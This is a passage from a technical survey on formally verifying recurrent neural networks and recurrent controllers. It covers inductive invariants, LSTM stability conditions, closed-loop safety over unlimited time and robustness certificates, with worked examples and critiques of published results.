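The feed-forward network, which they call the snapshot network, represents a single time step without fixing which one. RnnVerify replaces each memory unit, which holds a neuron's value from the previous step, with an ordinary input $m$ that has the same outgoing weights. It also adds an input $t$ for the time step. For the toy neuron, the snapshot network computes $v = \max(0, m+x)$. Without further constraints $m$ could be anything, so RnnVerify restricts it with a template:

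$$\alpha_l\,(t-1)\;\le\; m\;\le\;\alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

The factor is $t-1$ because the memory at step $t$ holds the value from step $t-1$, and at step 1 it holds 0. The task is to find slopes $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ that are valid and useful.

To prove the earlier requirement that the toy neuron's output stays below 16 for five steps, RnnVerify can try $\alpha_u = 3$. It sends Marabou two queries, and the proof succeeds if neither has a solution.

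- The invariant query assumes $-3\le x\le 3$ and $m\le 3(t-1)$ and searches for a new value $v > 3t$. There is none, because $v$ is at most $3(t-1)+3 = 3t$. The bound therefore carries over to the next step.
- The property query adds $1\le t\le 5$ and searches for an output of 16 or more. There is none here either, because the largest possible output is $3\cdot 4+3 = 15$.

Together these prove the requirement. A solution to the property query would not necessarily be a real violation, since the network might never reach that value of $m$ at that time.

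For a single memory unit, RnnVerify finds the slope by binary search. The slope is too small if the invariant query has a solution, and too large if only the property query has one. For the toy neuron, the search starts from a range of 0 to 8 and takes three attempts.

| Slope tried | Invariant query | Property query | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No solution | Solution: output 19 at step 5 | Try a smaller slope |
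| 2 | Solution: $2(t-1)+3 > 2t$ | Not needed | Try a larger slope |
| 3 | No solution | No solution | Property proved |

If the range becomes very narrow without a success, the search ends without a verdict.

The requirement fails at step 6, where the output can reach 18. The inequality $m \le 3(t-1)$ remains true at every step, but the bound loosens as $t$ grows, so it can limit the output only up to a stated length. RnnVerify therefore gives proofs for long horizons rather than for all time steps.

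The template can also force a bound to grow when the state stays bounded. For the neuron with weight 0.5, the smallest valid slope is 3, because the first input can produce a state of 3. After 180 steps the bound is therefore 540, although the state never exceeds 6. A template with an added constant, $m\le\alpha_u(t-1)+\beta$, could express the constant bound of 6 by setting $\alpha_u=0$ and $\beta=6$. Jacoby and colleagues chose the simpler form because feed-forward verifiers handle linear constraints well, and they note that their reduction also works with richer templates.

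### Several memory units

When each layer has one memory unit, RnnVerify works from the first layer to the last, using the bounds it has already proved. An example in the paper's appendix shows a difficulty with this approach. The toy neuron feeds a second neuron that adds up everything it receives. At step $t$ the first neuron is at most $3t$, so the second is at most $3+6+\dots+3t$, which is 45 at step 5. Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound $9(t-1)$ for the second memory.

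That bound is true for all five steps, but it is not inductive. At step 5 it allows a memory of 36, and the first neuron can add 15. The sum of 51 exceeds the next step's bound of 45, so the invariant query has a solution. The smallest slope that passes for five steps is 15. With that slope, the property query allows an output of 75, so the bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 60, as the example requires. The slope must also be at least $3T_{\max}$, so the smallest valid slope depends on the horizon.

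Units in the same layer are harder still, because each may need the other's bound. Suppose two units follow

$$v_1 = \max(0,\; m_1+m_2-x),\qquad v_2=\max(0,\; -m_1+m_2+x)$$

with inputs between −3 and 3, for three steps. Upper slopes of 8 and 0 pass the check for $v_1$, since $8(t-1)+3\le 8t$. But $v_2$ can be positive, and its own check needs a slope of at least 3. With that change, $v_1$ can reach $16+6+3=25$ at step 3, above its limit of 24, so its slope has to rise too. Slopes of 9 and 3 pass together.

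RnnVerify avoids this back-and-forth by solving for all the slopes of a layer at once. It writes the checks for every step from 1 to $T_{\max}$ as a mixed-integer linear program and minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones. The solver either returns valid slopes or reports that none exist. If the resulting bounds are too loose for the property query, RnnVerify adds constraints that force each slope to be slightly tighter and solves again. The program grows with $T_{\max}$, but it covers one layer instead of the whole network, and solving it was never the bottleneck in the experiments.

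### What RnnVerify proved

RnnVerify finished the 180-step query in 2.5 seconds on a network kept especially small to allow a comparison with unrolling. The main test ran six networks of about 220 neurons each on 25 inputs, at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%). The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. Invariant queries took up 85% of the total time.

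Half of the proofs (950) come from the two smallest networks, where every query succeeded. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved robust at selected horizons.

| Memory units in the two recurrent layers | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
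| 4 and 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 0 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With eight memory units, 20 of the 25 proofs failed once a third time step was added. So the method's running time scales well with the horizon, but its precision does not always do so. The number of interacting units seems to matter more than the number of steps.

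The test was also easier than real speech, because each input was a random vector repeated at every time step, whereas a recording varies over time. Each query checked only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the first, leaving the other 18 of the networks' 20 speakers unchecked. The counterexamples that Tran and colleagues found with exact stars are another reason to be cautious about the total.

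### Invariants that are not boxes

RnnVerify bounds every memory unit separately, so at any given time its invariant is a box. Some networks stay within a small region and still have no invariant box, because of the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar give an example that combines the familiar 45-degree rotation with a scaling by about 0.85 and a small input:

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}x_t,\qquad -\epsilon\le x_t\le\epsilon$$

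Starting from zero, the state stays within $4.67\epsilon$ of the origin, but every update enlarges a centred box by at least 20%, so no finite box is invariant.

A disc of radius $4.67\epsilon$ is invariant, because rotation does not change its shape. Xie and Alanwar prove that for fixed updates of this kind, with one real input per step, the disc's radius is at most $\pi/2$ times the largest distance the states can reach from its centre. So discs lose some precision, but the loss does not grow over time.

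A more flexible choice is a polytope, a bounded region described by any number of linear inequalities. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ARC) build polytope invariants in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020). They start with a polytope $P$ of reachable states and compute its image, the set of all states one update later. If the image lies inside $P$, then $P$ is an invariant and they stop. Otherwise, they enlarge $P$ to include the image and try again. If the enlarged polytope reaches the unsafe region, they go back to the exact image of the original polytope and look for an invariant from there.

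Enlarging to the smallest convex set around both regions is precise, but it takes long to compute and the process might never end. For the neuron with weight 0.5, joining the intervals gives $[0,3]$, $[0,4.5]$, $[0,5.25]$ and so on without end. Widening, a standard technique in program analysis, guarantees that the process ends by dropping inequalities that keep changing. For this neuron, it would drop the upper bound.

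Zhang, Shinn and colleagues use a faster method. They keep the direction of each face of the polytope and move the face outwards until the polytope contains the image. They then intersect the result with the smallest box that contains both the original polytope and the image. For example, take the triangle given by $h_1\ge0$, $h_2\ge0$ and $h_1+h_2\le4$, and suppose the image contains the point $(3,2)$. The last inequality becomes $h_1+h_2\le5$, and the box limits each coordinate to 4. This method does not guarantee that the process ends either.

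### A network that judges moving dots

They tested this on a ReLU network with seven hidden neurons, trained on a task from neuroscience. A person watches dots that move randomly with a slight drift to the left or right, then reports the direction by looking to one side. The network receives the motion signal as a sequence of numbers. It runs for 110 steps, with 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response.

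The permitted inputs stay the same within each phase, so one invariant can cover a whole phase. An invariant for the moving dots is safe if every state in it leads to the right response, which the verifier checks with interval arithmetic. A successful proof would therefore also hold for dots that moved for longer than 50 steps.

The main requirement was that the network choose correctly whenever all the evidence points the same way and the strength of that evidence lies in a given range. The researchers tried 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each. The network violates the requirement in three of these ranges. Interval arithmetic alone settled 19 of the 30. The table shows how many ranges each method settled.

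| Method | Simple ranges (of 19) | Hard, positive evidence (of 8) | Hard, negative evidence (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Merged polytopes, refined when too loose | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Polytope invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Exact star sets | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Star sets with interval approximation | 19 | 3 | 3 |

Invariants settled 27 of the 30 ranges, the most of any method. The other three, all with negative evidence, timed out with every polytope method, but star sets solved each in half a second. The ranges with positive evidence were difficult because they produced too many polytopes, and an invariant removes the need to follow a polytope any further. With negative evidence, the polytopes developed too many faces, up to about 100,000 within 15 steps, which star sets handle better. However, an invariant requires checking that one set contains another, and a star has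 to be converted back into an ordinary polytope for that check.

A harder requirement was that one strong signal in the wrong direction, early in the sequence, must not change the choice. Invariants settled 23 of 48 cases and exact star sets settled 29, and each method settled some that the other could not. So finding an invariant is often difficult even with seven neurons. The calculations also use floating-point numbers without strict control of rounding errors. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues believe these errors are insignificant but do not prove it.

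### A bound for every LSTM cell

For an LSTM with bounded inputs, an invariant is available without any search. The output $h_t$ is a sigmoid times a tanh, so each of its coordinates lies between −1 and 1. With $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ both bounded, the inputs to the gates are bounded too. Let $f_{\max}$ and $i_{\max}$ be the largest values the forget gate and input gate can take. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so $f_{\max}<1$. The candidate lies between −1 and 1, and the cell update gives

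$$|c_t| \;\le\; f_{\max}\,|c_{t-1}| + i_{\max}$$

for each coordinate. Now suppose $|c_{t-1}|$ is at most $B = i_{\max}/(1-f_{\max})$. Then

$$|c_t|\;\le\; f_{\max}B + i_{\max} \;=\; f_{\max}B + (1-f_{\max})B \;=\; B$$

The start state is zero, so $|c_t|\le i_{\max}/(1-f_{\max})$ at every time step. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly tighter bound that multiplies $i_{\max}$ by the candidate's largest absolute value, $u_{\max}$.

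For the one-unit LSTM in the earlier worked example, with $x$ in $[0.9,1.1]$, the two gates are at most 0.891 and the candidate is at most 0.976. The tighter version gives a cell bound of 7.97. But if the input stays at 1.1, the cell rises from 0 to only about 1.26.

The formula assumes that the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate are at their extremes at every step, which is the same loss of correlation that widened the boxes. The bound is loosest for units that retain information over many steps, because these need a forget gate close to 1. If $f_{\max}$ is 0.99 and the input gate can approach 1, the bound is 100, and with 0.999 it is 1,000. Large layers can easily reach such values of $f_{\max}$. A forget gate with 100 recurrent weights of size 0.05 can receive an input of 5 from these weights alone, which gives $f_{\max}=0.993$ and a bound of about 149. The tanh of a number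 between −149 and 149 can be almost anything between −1 and 1, so the bound doesn't narrow the known range of $h_t$.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by applying it repeatedly. The cell bound and the output gate's largest value together limit $|h_t|$, often to less than 1. A smaller $|h_t|$ lowers the largest gate values, which lowers the cell bound, and so on. The bounds from each iteration define an invariant, so the verifier can stop after any iteration. In the one-unit example, the bound falls from 7.97 to 6.46, then 6.32, and settles near 6.30, which is still about five times what a constant input of 1.1 produces.

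### Stability conditions

Control engineers have a related notion called input-to-state stability. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, apply it to LSTMs. Write $s_t$ for the pair $(h_t, c_t)$. The network is input-to-state stable if

$$\lVert s_t\rVert \;\le\; \beta(\lVert s_0\rVert, t) + \gamma_x\big(\max_k \lVert x_k\rVert\big) + \gamma_b\big(\lVert b^{(u)}\rVert\big)$$

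for all start states and permitted inputs. The term $\beta$ shrinks to zero over time, and $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma_b$ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The cell bound already shows that the state stays finite. Stability adds that the bound gets smaller with the inputs and the candidate's bias $b^{(u)}$, and that the start state's contribution to it dies out.

Bonassi and colleagues prove that an LSTM has this property if its weights satisfy two inequalities:

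$$(1+o_{\max})\,f_{\max} < 1,\qquad (1+o_{\max})\,i_{\max}\,\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_1 < 1$$

Here $o_{\max}$ is the limit on the output gate, and $\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values in the candidate's recurrent matrix. The proof follows the total size of the state, $V_t = \lVert c_t\rVert_1+\lVert h_t\rVert_1$. Since $|\tanh z|\le|z|$, the output is at most $o_{\max}$ times the new cell in size, so $V_t \le (1+o_{\max})\lVert c_t\rVert_1$. Substituting the cell update gives

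$$V_t \;\le\; (1+o_{\max})f_{\max}\lVert c_{t-1}\rVert_1 + (1+o_{\max})\,i_{\max}\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_1\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert_1 + K$$

where $K$ depends only on the inputs and the bias. If both coefficients are at most some $q<1$, then $V_t\le qV_{t-1}+K$, and therefore $V_t\le q^tV_0+K/(1-q)$ for every $t$.

These inequalities are restrictive. Bonassi and colleagues compute the gate limits from sums of absolute values, so no limit can be below ½. Because $o_{\max}$ is at least ½, the first inequality requires $f_{\max}<2/3$. After ten steps, a cell in such a network retains less than 2% of its original value.

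Terzi and colleagues replace the two inequalities with a single one, $f_{\max}+o_{\max}\,i_{\max}\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_2<1$, where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This allows longer memory, but only if the candidate hardly depends on the previous output. With $f_{\max}=0.9$, the norm has to be below 0.4 even in the best case. The one-unit example fails this test too, with a left-hand side of 1.68.

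Even when a network passes, the guaranteed bound may be too wide to be useful. Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge this and check safety by sampling instead. They trained a five-cell LSTM to imitate a simulated chemical reactor, with the stability inequalities as constraints, and it reproduced the reactor's behaviour well. They then ran it on 2,964 random input sequences of 2,000 steps and recorded the largest output. This gives 99.9999% confidence that at most 1% of sequences from the same distribution exceed that value. The method is practical for ordinary operation, but it doesn't protect against inputs deliberately chosen to cause a failure.

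### Comparing two runs

Input-to-state stability limits how large a state can get. Robustness is about how far apart two states can get, which requires a stronger property called incremental stability:

$$\lVert s_t - s'_t\rVert \;\le\; \beta(\lVert s_0-s'_0\rVert,t) + \gamma\big(\max_k\lVert x_k-x'_k\rVert\big)$$

If a network starts from the same state on two input sequences that never differ by more than $\delta$, its states on the two sequences never differ by more than $\gamma(\delta)$, however long the sequences are. When $\gamma(\delta)$ is too small to change the order of the class scores, the prediction is robust at every length.

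Terzi and colleagues also give a condition for this property. In rearranged form it is

$$o_{\max}\,\alpha \;<\; (1-f_{\max})\Big(1-\tfrac14\tanh(c_{\max})\lVert U^{(o)}\rVert_2\Big)$$

$$\alpha = \tfrac14\lVert U^{(f)}\rVert_2\, c_{\max} + i_{\max}\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_2 + \tfrac14\lVert U^{(i)}\rVert_2\,u_{\max}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the cell bound. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The cell bound appears because a change in the forget gate matters more when the cell is large, so a loose bound makes the condition harder to meet. With $f_{\max}=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=100$, the norm of $U^{(f)}$ would have to be below 0.0008, which leaves the forget gate almost independent of the previous output.

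The repeated tightening by Yoshihara and colleagues helps most here. They computed the condition, which requires a number describing how fast differences shrink to stay below 1, for 20 randomly initialised LSTMs. Twenty rounds of tightening lowered this number by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. They also derived a limit on recovery time, which is how long the output can remain disturbed after a burst of faulty inputs ends. The limit depends only on the weights, so it holds for any burst within the permitted input range.

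Later work has extended these conditions to other networks. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) proves incremental stability for a simplified relative of the GRU, again using an invariant set. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the strictness of the GRU conditions to their use of worst-case norms. It instead uses an older control-theory technique that separates a system into a linear part and a nonlinear feedback.

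Ordinary training may not produce a network that meets such conditions. In *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs to predict 12 temperatures in an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. Their condition for input-to-state stability is $f_{\max}+i_{\max}\lVert U^{(u)}\rVert_\infty<1$, which does not involve the output gate. The normally trained network did not meet this condition. A network trained with a penalty for violating the condition met it and also predicted the temperatures more accurately, although the test set was a single experiment.

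An oven gradually loses the effect of past heating, so a network that forgets is a natural model of it. By contrast, when Yoshihara and colleagues strengthened the penalty on a simulated system of two water tanks, the network recovered faster from disturbances but predicted the water level less accurately. They expect a larger loss of accuracy on tasks that depend on long-term memory.

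## Recurrent networks as controllers and safety over unlimited time

The invariants and stability conditions so far assume that every input comes from a fixed range. A controller partly determines its own inputs. It observes its environment and acts, and the action changes what it observes next. Engineers call this a closed loop. If $w_t$ is the state of the environment, one turn of the loop is

$$x_t = o(w_t),\qquad h_t = F(x_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad a_t = g(h_t),\qquad w_{t+1}\in\tau(w_t,a_t)$$

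The function $o$ gives the observation, which may leave out part of the environment's state, such as speeds. A recurrent controller can compensate by remembering earlier observations. The function $g$ turns the hidden state into an action. The transition $\tau$ gives a set of possible next states because disturbances such as wind may affect the result.

A verifier has to bound the pair $(w,h)$ jointly. Suppose a cart is at a position $w$ between −1 and 1, and the controller's action is $a=-w/2$. The next position is $w+a=w/2$, which lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$. A verifier that bounds positions and actions separately adds $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.5,0.5]$ and gets $[-1.5,1.5]$.

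### Requirements about time

Requirements for controllers usually concern whole runs of the system, and linear temporal logic expresses them with a few operators. Hosseini and colleagues use a version whose basic conditions are linear inequalities on the environment's state.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every step | The pole never tips past 9 degrees |
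| Eventually $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step | The pendulum reaches the top |
| $\psi$ until $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step, and $\psi$ holds at every step before it | The lander stays upright until it touches down |

Operators can be nested. "Eventually always at the target" means the agent arrives and stays, while "always eventually at the target" allows it to leave as long as it keeps coming back. Each operator also has a bounded version, such as "within ten steps".

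### Using the safe region as the invariant

The first algorithm for unlimited time, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, proves requirements of the form "always in $C$", where $C$ is a region of environment states. It collects the set $A$ of all actions the controller could ever take while its observations come from $C$. A mixed-integer linear program then checks that one step stays inside:

$$\tau(C, A)\subseteq C$$

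If this holds and the system starts in $C$, it never leaves.

The check often fails for safe systems because it uses $C$ itself as the invariant. Suppose $C$ contains all positions between −1 and 1, at any speed up to 0.5 per step. A cart at position 1 moving outwards at full speed will be at 1.5 one step later, whatever the controller does. A good controller might never let the cart reach that state, but the check includes it anyway. A proof would need a smaller invariant inside $C$ that excludes such states.

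The check also combines every state in $C$ with every action in $A$, so it would reject the safe controller $a=-w/2$. The published algorithm returns "false" in these cases, which means only that the proof failed.

Finding $A$ is itself difficult because the actions depend on a memory that any number of past observations may have shaped. The pseudocode doesn't make clear how the algorithm finds $A$. It begins by setting the last layer's values equal to $C$, but those values are actions and $C$ is a set of environment states. The paper is a short extended abstract and reports no experiments.

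### Undecidable even with a trivial environment

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every temporal requirement. Their proof uses an environment that only stores the controller's last action and returns it as the next observation, so the result follows from Chen and colleagues' work on recurrent networks that simulate Turing machines.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that the controller doesn't even need a memory, since a feed-forward ReLU network is enough. The environment again returns the action unchanged, so the loop acts as the memory. The network's three inputs are the current line number $p$ of a two-counter program and the values of its two counters. Each pass through the loop carries out one instruction.

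Each instruction has its own group of neurons, which must change the values only when the program is at that instruction's line. The group for line $\ell$ checks this by computing $\max(0,\,1-|p-\ell|)$, where $p$ is the current line number. The result is 1 when $p=\ell$ and 0 at every other whole number. Every other group passes the three values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies. A ReLU network cannot compute a true step function because its output is continuous. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for memoryless controllers was wrong because it relied on building one.

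This construction works with six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single start state. It also works with one hidden layer if the network has more inputs and outputs and takes seven turns of the loop per instruction.

Finding violations is easier than proving safety. For a class of environments that includes systems switching between several linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann give an algorithm that checks runs of zero, one, two and more steps in turn. It eventually finds any violation that exists, but it never stops if the system is safe.

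### Three procedures

Hosseini and colleagues combine three procedures, each of which can settle only some questions.

The simplest verification method examines all runs up to a chosen number of steps. It can prove that the system eventually reaches a target, for example if every run does so within 20 steps, and it can refute the claim that the system always stays in the safe region, for example if some run leaves it at step 7.

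Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier pair $(w,h)$ of environment state and controller memory without having reached the target. The system can then repeat the loop forever, which refutes the claim that it eventually reaches the target. Both parts of the pair must repeat, because a controller with a different memory may act differently in the same environment state.

The third procedure searches for an inductive invariant over the pairs in two ways. The first starts from the initial pairs and adds those reachable after each further step until nothing new appears, which gives the smallest invariant. The second starts from every conceivable pair and computes which remain possible after one step, two steps and so on. If all the remaining pairs are safe at some step, and the real system was safe up to that point, then the system is safe forever.

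The second search can finish even when the first never does. Take the neuron $h_t=\max(0,\,0.5h_{t-1}+x_t)$ from the previous section, with inputs between −3 and 3, and suppose its state must stay below 10. The first search starts from 0, and its upper bound keeps rising towards 6, so each step adds new states. The second starts from all states between 0 and 100, and its upper bound falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.875 and then 8.94, which completes the proof after five steps.

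| Procedure | Always | Eventually | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of limited length | Can refute | Can prove | Can prove or refute |
| Lasso search | No use | Can refute | Can refute |
| Invariants | Can prove | Can refute | Can refute |

An invariant refutes "eventually $\varphi$" by proving "always not $\varphi$". None of the procedures is certain to reach a verdict.

The lasso algorithm as printed has a flaw. It reports a loop whenever the set of pairs after $t$ steps overlaps the set after some earlier number of steps, but with several start states the overlap may come from two different runs. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at each step. Its possible values are 0 and 1 at the start, and 1 and 2 after one step. Both sets include 1, so the algorithm would report that the counter may never reach 10, although it always does. The paper's definition of a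 lasso correctly requires a single run, and an integer program can enforce this by setting the variables for two time steps of the same run equal. The paper does not specify whether its software does so.

### Solving the constraints

All three procedures need to compute or describe the possible pairs after each step. The faster method, bound propagation through time, encloses these pairs in a box or linear bounds and updates the enclosure at each pass through the loop. It is sound but incomplete, and it cannot support lasso search because two over-approximations may overlap even when the true sets do not.

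The exact method, recursive mixed-integer linear programming, adds variables and constraints for one more turn of the loop to the constraints for step $t-1$. The program grows linearly with the number of steps, and Hosseini and Lomuscio report that it needs fewer variables than unrolling. Solving it can still take exponential time because each ReLU may need a binary variable.

Adaptive splitting uses the fast method to simplify the exact one. If bound propagation shows that a ReLU's input is never negative, the ReLU outputs its input unchanged and needs no such variable. If the input is never positive, the ReLU always outputs 0, so it needs no variable either.

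The paper illustrates this with a small network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+z_{t-1}\big),\qquad z_0=0$$

The task is to prove that $z$ is at most 2 after two steps and after three steps. Interval bounds on $z$ grow from $[0,1]$ to $[0,2]$ to $[0,3]$, so they prove the requirement for two steps but not for three. They also show that $x_1+x_2$ is never negative, which removes one ReLU. The exact method can then prove that the first inner term never exceeds the second, so $z$ is always 0 and both requirements hold.

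### Results on standard control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two libraries of reinforcement learning environments. They replaced the trigonometric functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs apply to these approximations. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds.

In Cart Pole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. It observes the cart's position and the pole's angle. The pole's angle must always stay within a limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The table shows running times in seconds for a search of at most nine steps.

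| Controller | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| One layer of 32 units | 41.3 | Time limit | 7,571 | Time limit |
| Two layers of 16 units | 9.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

The 16-unit controller violated every limit. The two-layer controller reportedly keeps the pole balanced forever. For the 32-unit controller, the software found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit. The same invariant also proves safety for the wider limits, but the software started a new search for each one instead of reusing it, and most of those searches ran out of time.

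These proofs need an independent check. Three of the four proofs for the two-layer controller finished at the first step of the search that starts from every conceivable pair. According to the pseudocode, that step succeeds only if every possible environment state meets the requirement. But the paper lists cart positions up to 4.8 as possible, and the requirement allows positions only up to 1. The experiments may have used a smaller range. The requirement as printed also limits the angle on only one side.

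Proving or refuting "eventually" properties took longer. A pendulum starts in an uncertain position, and the controller has to swing it close to upright. The researchers searched up to 20 steps, for four definitions of "close". For a controller with 10 units, each search took between 32 and 183 seconds. With 20 units, it took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of 10 units, one search finished after 2.4 hours and the other three reached the time limit. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases.

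The third task, Lunar Lander, allows a comparison with earlier methods. The controller has two layers of 32 units, and the requirement limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The recursive program without bound propagation is also the researchers' implementation of the 2023 method. The table gives the range of times, in seconds, across three tilt limits.

| Steps | RNSVerify (unrolling) | Recursive program alone | With bound propagation and splitting |
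|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | Time limit | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At five steps, the full method is about 150 to 170 times as fast as unrolling. The paper also claims a speed-up of around ten times over the recursive program alone at larger numbers of steps, but its own figures show only 1.3 to 4 times from four steps onwards. The very large gains come at one to three steps, where bound propagation alone is sometimes enough to decide the question.

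In the last task, two or four agents, each with two layers of 8 units, try to cover a set of landmarks. The researchers checked bounded versions of "eventually always at a landmark" and "always eventually at a landmark" for one agent, with limits of up to nine steps. Running times grew almost exponentially with the limit. The paper reports the first requirement as true and the second as false, but the first implies the second for the formulas as printed. An agent that arrives within $t$ steps and then stays for $t$ steps is never more than $t$ steps from next being at a landmark. The paper probably swapped the two labels.

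### Controllers without memory

Proofs over unlimited time came earlier for feed-forward controllers than for recurrent ones. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) compute over-approximations $X_0, X_1, X_2,\dots$ of the environment states after each step. They stop when the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones and none of the sets contains a bad state.

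Whether this works depends on the shape of the sets. In one example, a car starts 20 to 40 metres behind another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The controller can speed up or slow down the following car, and must avoid a collision. Boxes bound each car's position separately but not the distance between them, so the sets soon include collisions. Octagons also bound sums and differences of coordinates, which keeps the computed distance within safe limits. But the cars move further along the road at every step, so the newest octagon is never inside the earlier ones.

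Bacci and colleagues therefore let the user choose which directions to bound. Their template for this example bounds the distance but ignores the position on the road, so the sets of reachable states stop growing. They used such templates to verify controllers with two hidden layers of 64 units for this task and for Cart Pole, and with two hidden layers of 32 units for a bouncing ball.

A person can choose these directions because the coordinates have physical meanings. A recurrent controller with 32 units adds 32 coordinates with no obvious meaning, and the invariant has to bound them too. This is probably one reason results for controllers with memory are still limited to small networks.

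### Forward and backward reachable sets

Safety analysis can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to the starting states that lead to them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* does both with hybrid zonotopes, which add two-valued terms and linear equations to the shared error terms of an ordinary zonotope:

$$\{\,c+G\xi+B\beta \;:\; -1\le\xi_i\le 1,\;\; \beta_j\in\{-1,1\},\;\; A\xi+D\beta=b\,\}$$

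Each two-valued term $\beta_j$ selects one side of a ReLU whose input can have either sign. The exact star method would split the set in two at each such ReLU, but a hybrid zonotope remains a single object and gains four continuous terms, one two-valued term and three equations. After nine such ReLUs, it can represent up to $2^9 = 512$ pieces, although the solver may still have to search through them.

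The method computes the set of all pairs $(w_1,w_t)$, where $w_1$ is an initial state and $w_t$ is the state it leads to at step $t$. For example, suppose the loop computes $w_2=\max(0,\,w_1-1)$ for $w_1$ between 0 and 3. For forward analysis, the verifier restricts $w_1$. Restricting it to values between 2 and 3 gives $w_2$ between 1 and 2. For backward analysis, the verifier restricts $w_t$. If states of 1.5 or more are unsafe, restricting $w_2$ to those values gives the initial states that lead to them, which are those from 2.5 to 3.

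The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs. A recurrent network with 4 units imitates the carts, and another with 8 units imitates their controller. The paper computes exact reachable sets up to step 5, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, and finds the initial states that lead to a chosen unsafe region. The sets are exact for the two networks, but real carts may behave differently from the network that imitates them.

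The method still covers only a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a method for controllers without memory in nonlinear environments, has the same limit.

### Proofs from a decreasing function

Lyapunov functions, from control theory, offer another way to prove safety over unlimited time. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. If this holds throughout a region $V\le c$, a system that starts in the region never leaves it, so the region is an inductive invariant. Under mild conditions, the decrease also forces the system towards the target.

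Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use convex optimisation to search for these functions and extend the approach to recurrent controllers. This requires activation functions that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, so they introduce two that imitate common smooth ones. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) adds the controller's internal state to that of the environment, so that $V$ depends on both. Its general controller model includes LSTMs.

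## What a certificate guarantees

A Lyapunov function or an inductive invariant proves a fact about equations. How much a user can conclude from it about a running system depends on how well the equations describe that system and on whether the proved fact is the one the user needs.

### One sentence and its permitted edits

Zhang and colleagues tested a normally trained LSTM on a film review containing the phrase "an astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness". The LSTM changed its rating from negative to positive after they replaced "astonishing" with "astounding" and "lack" with "absence". An ARC certificate would rule this out by proving that a network with particular weights labels as "negative" both this review and every version of it with at most two stop words deleted and at most two words replaced by synonyms from a given list.

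A critic could also write that passion and uniqueness are astonishingly absent. No combination of the listed edits produces this wording, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate also does not cover a third substitution.

The list can also permit too many substitutions. If it gives "inexpensive" as a synonym for "cheap", a certificate for "the film looks cheap" would prove that the network also rates "the film looks inexpensive" as negative. The proof is valid, but a good classifier might treat the two sentences differently.

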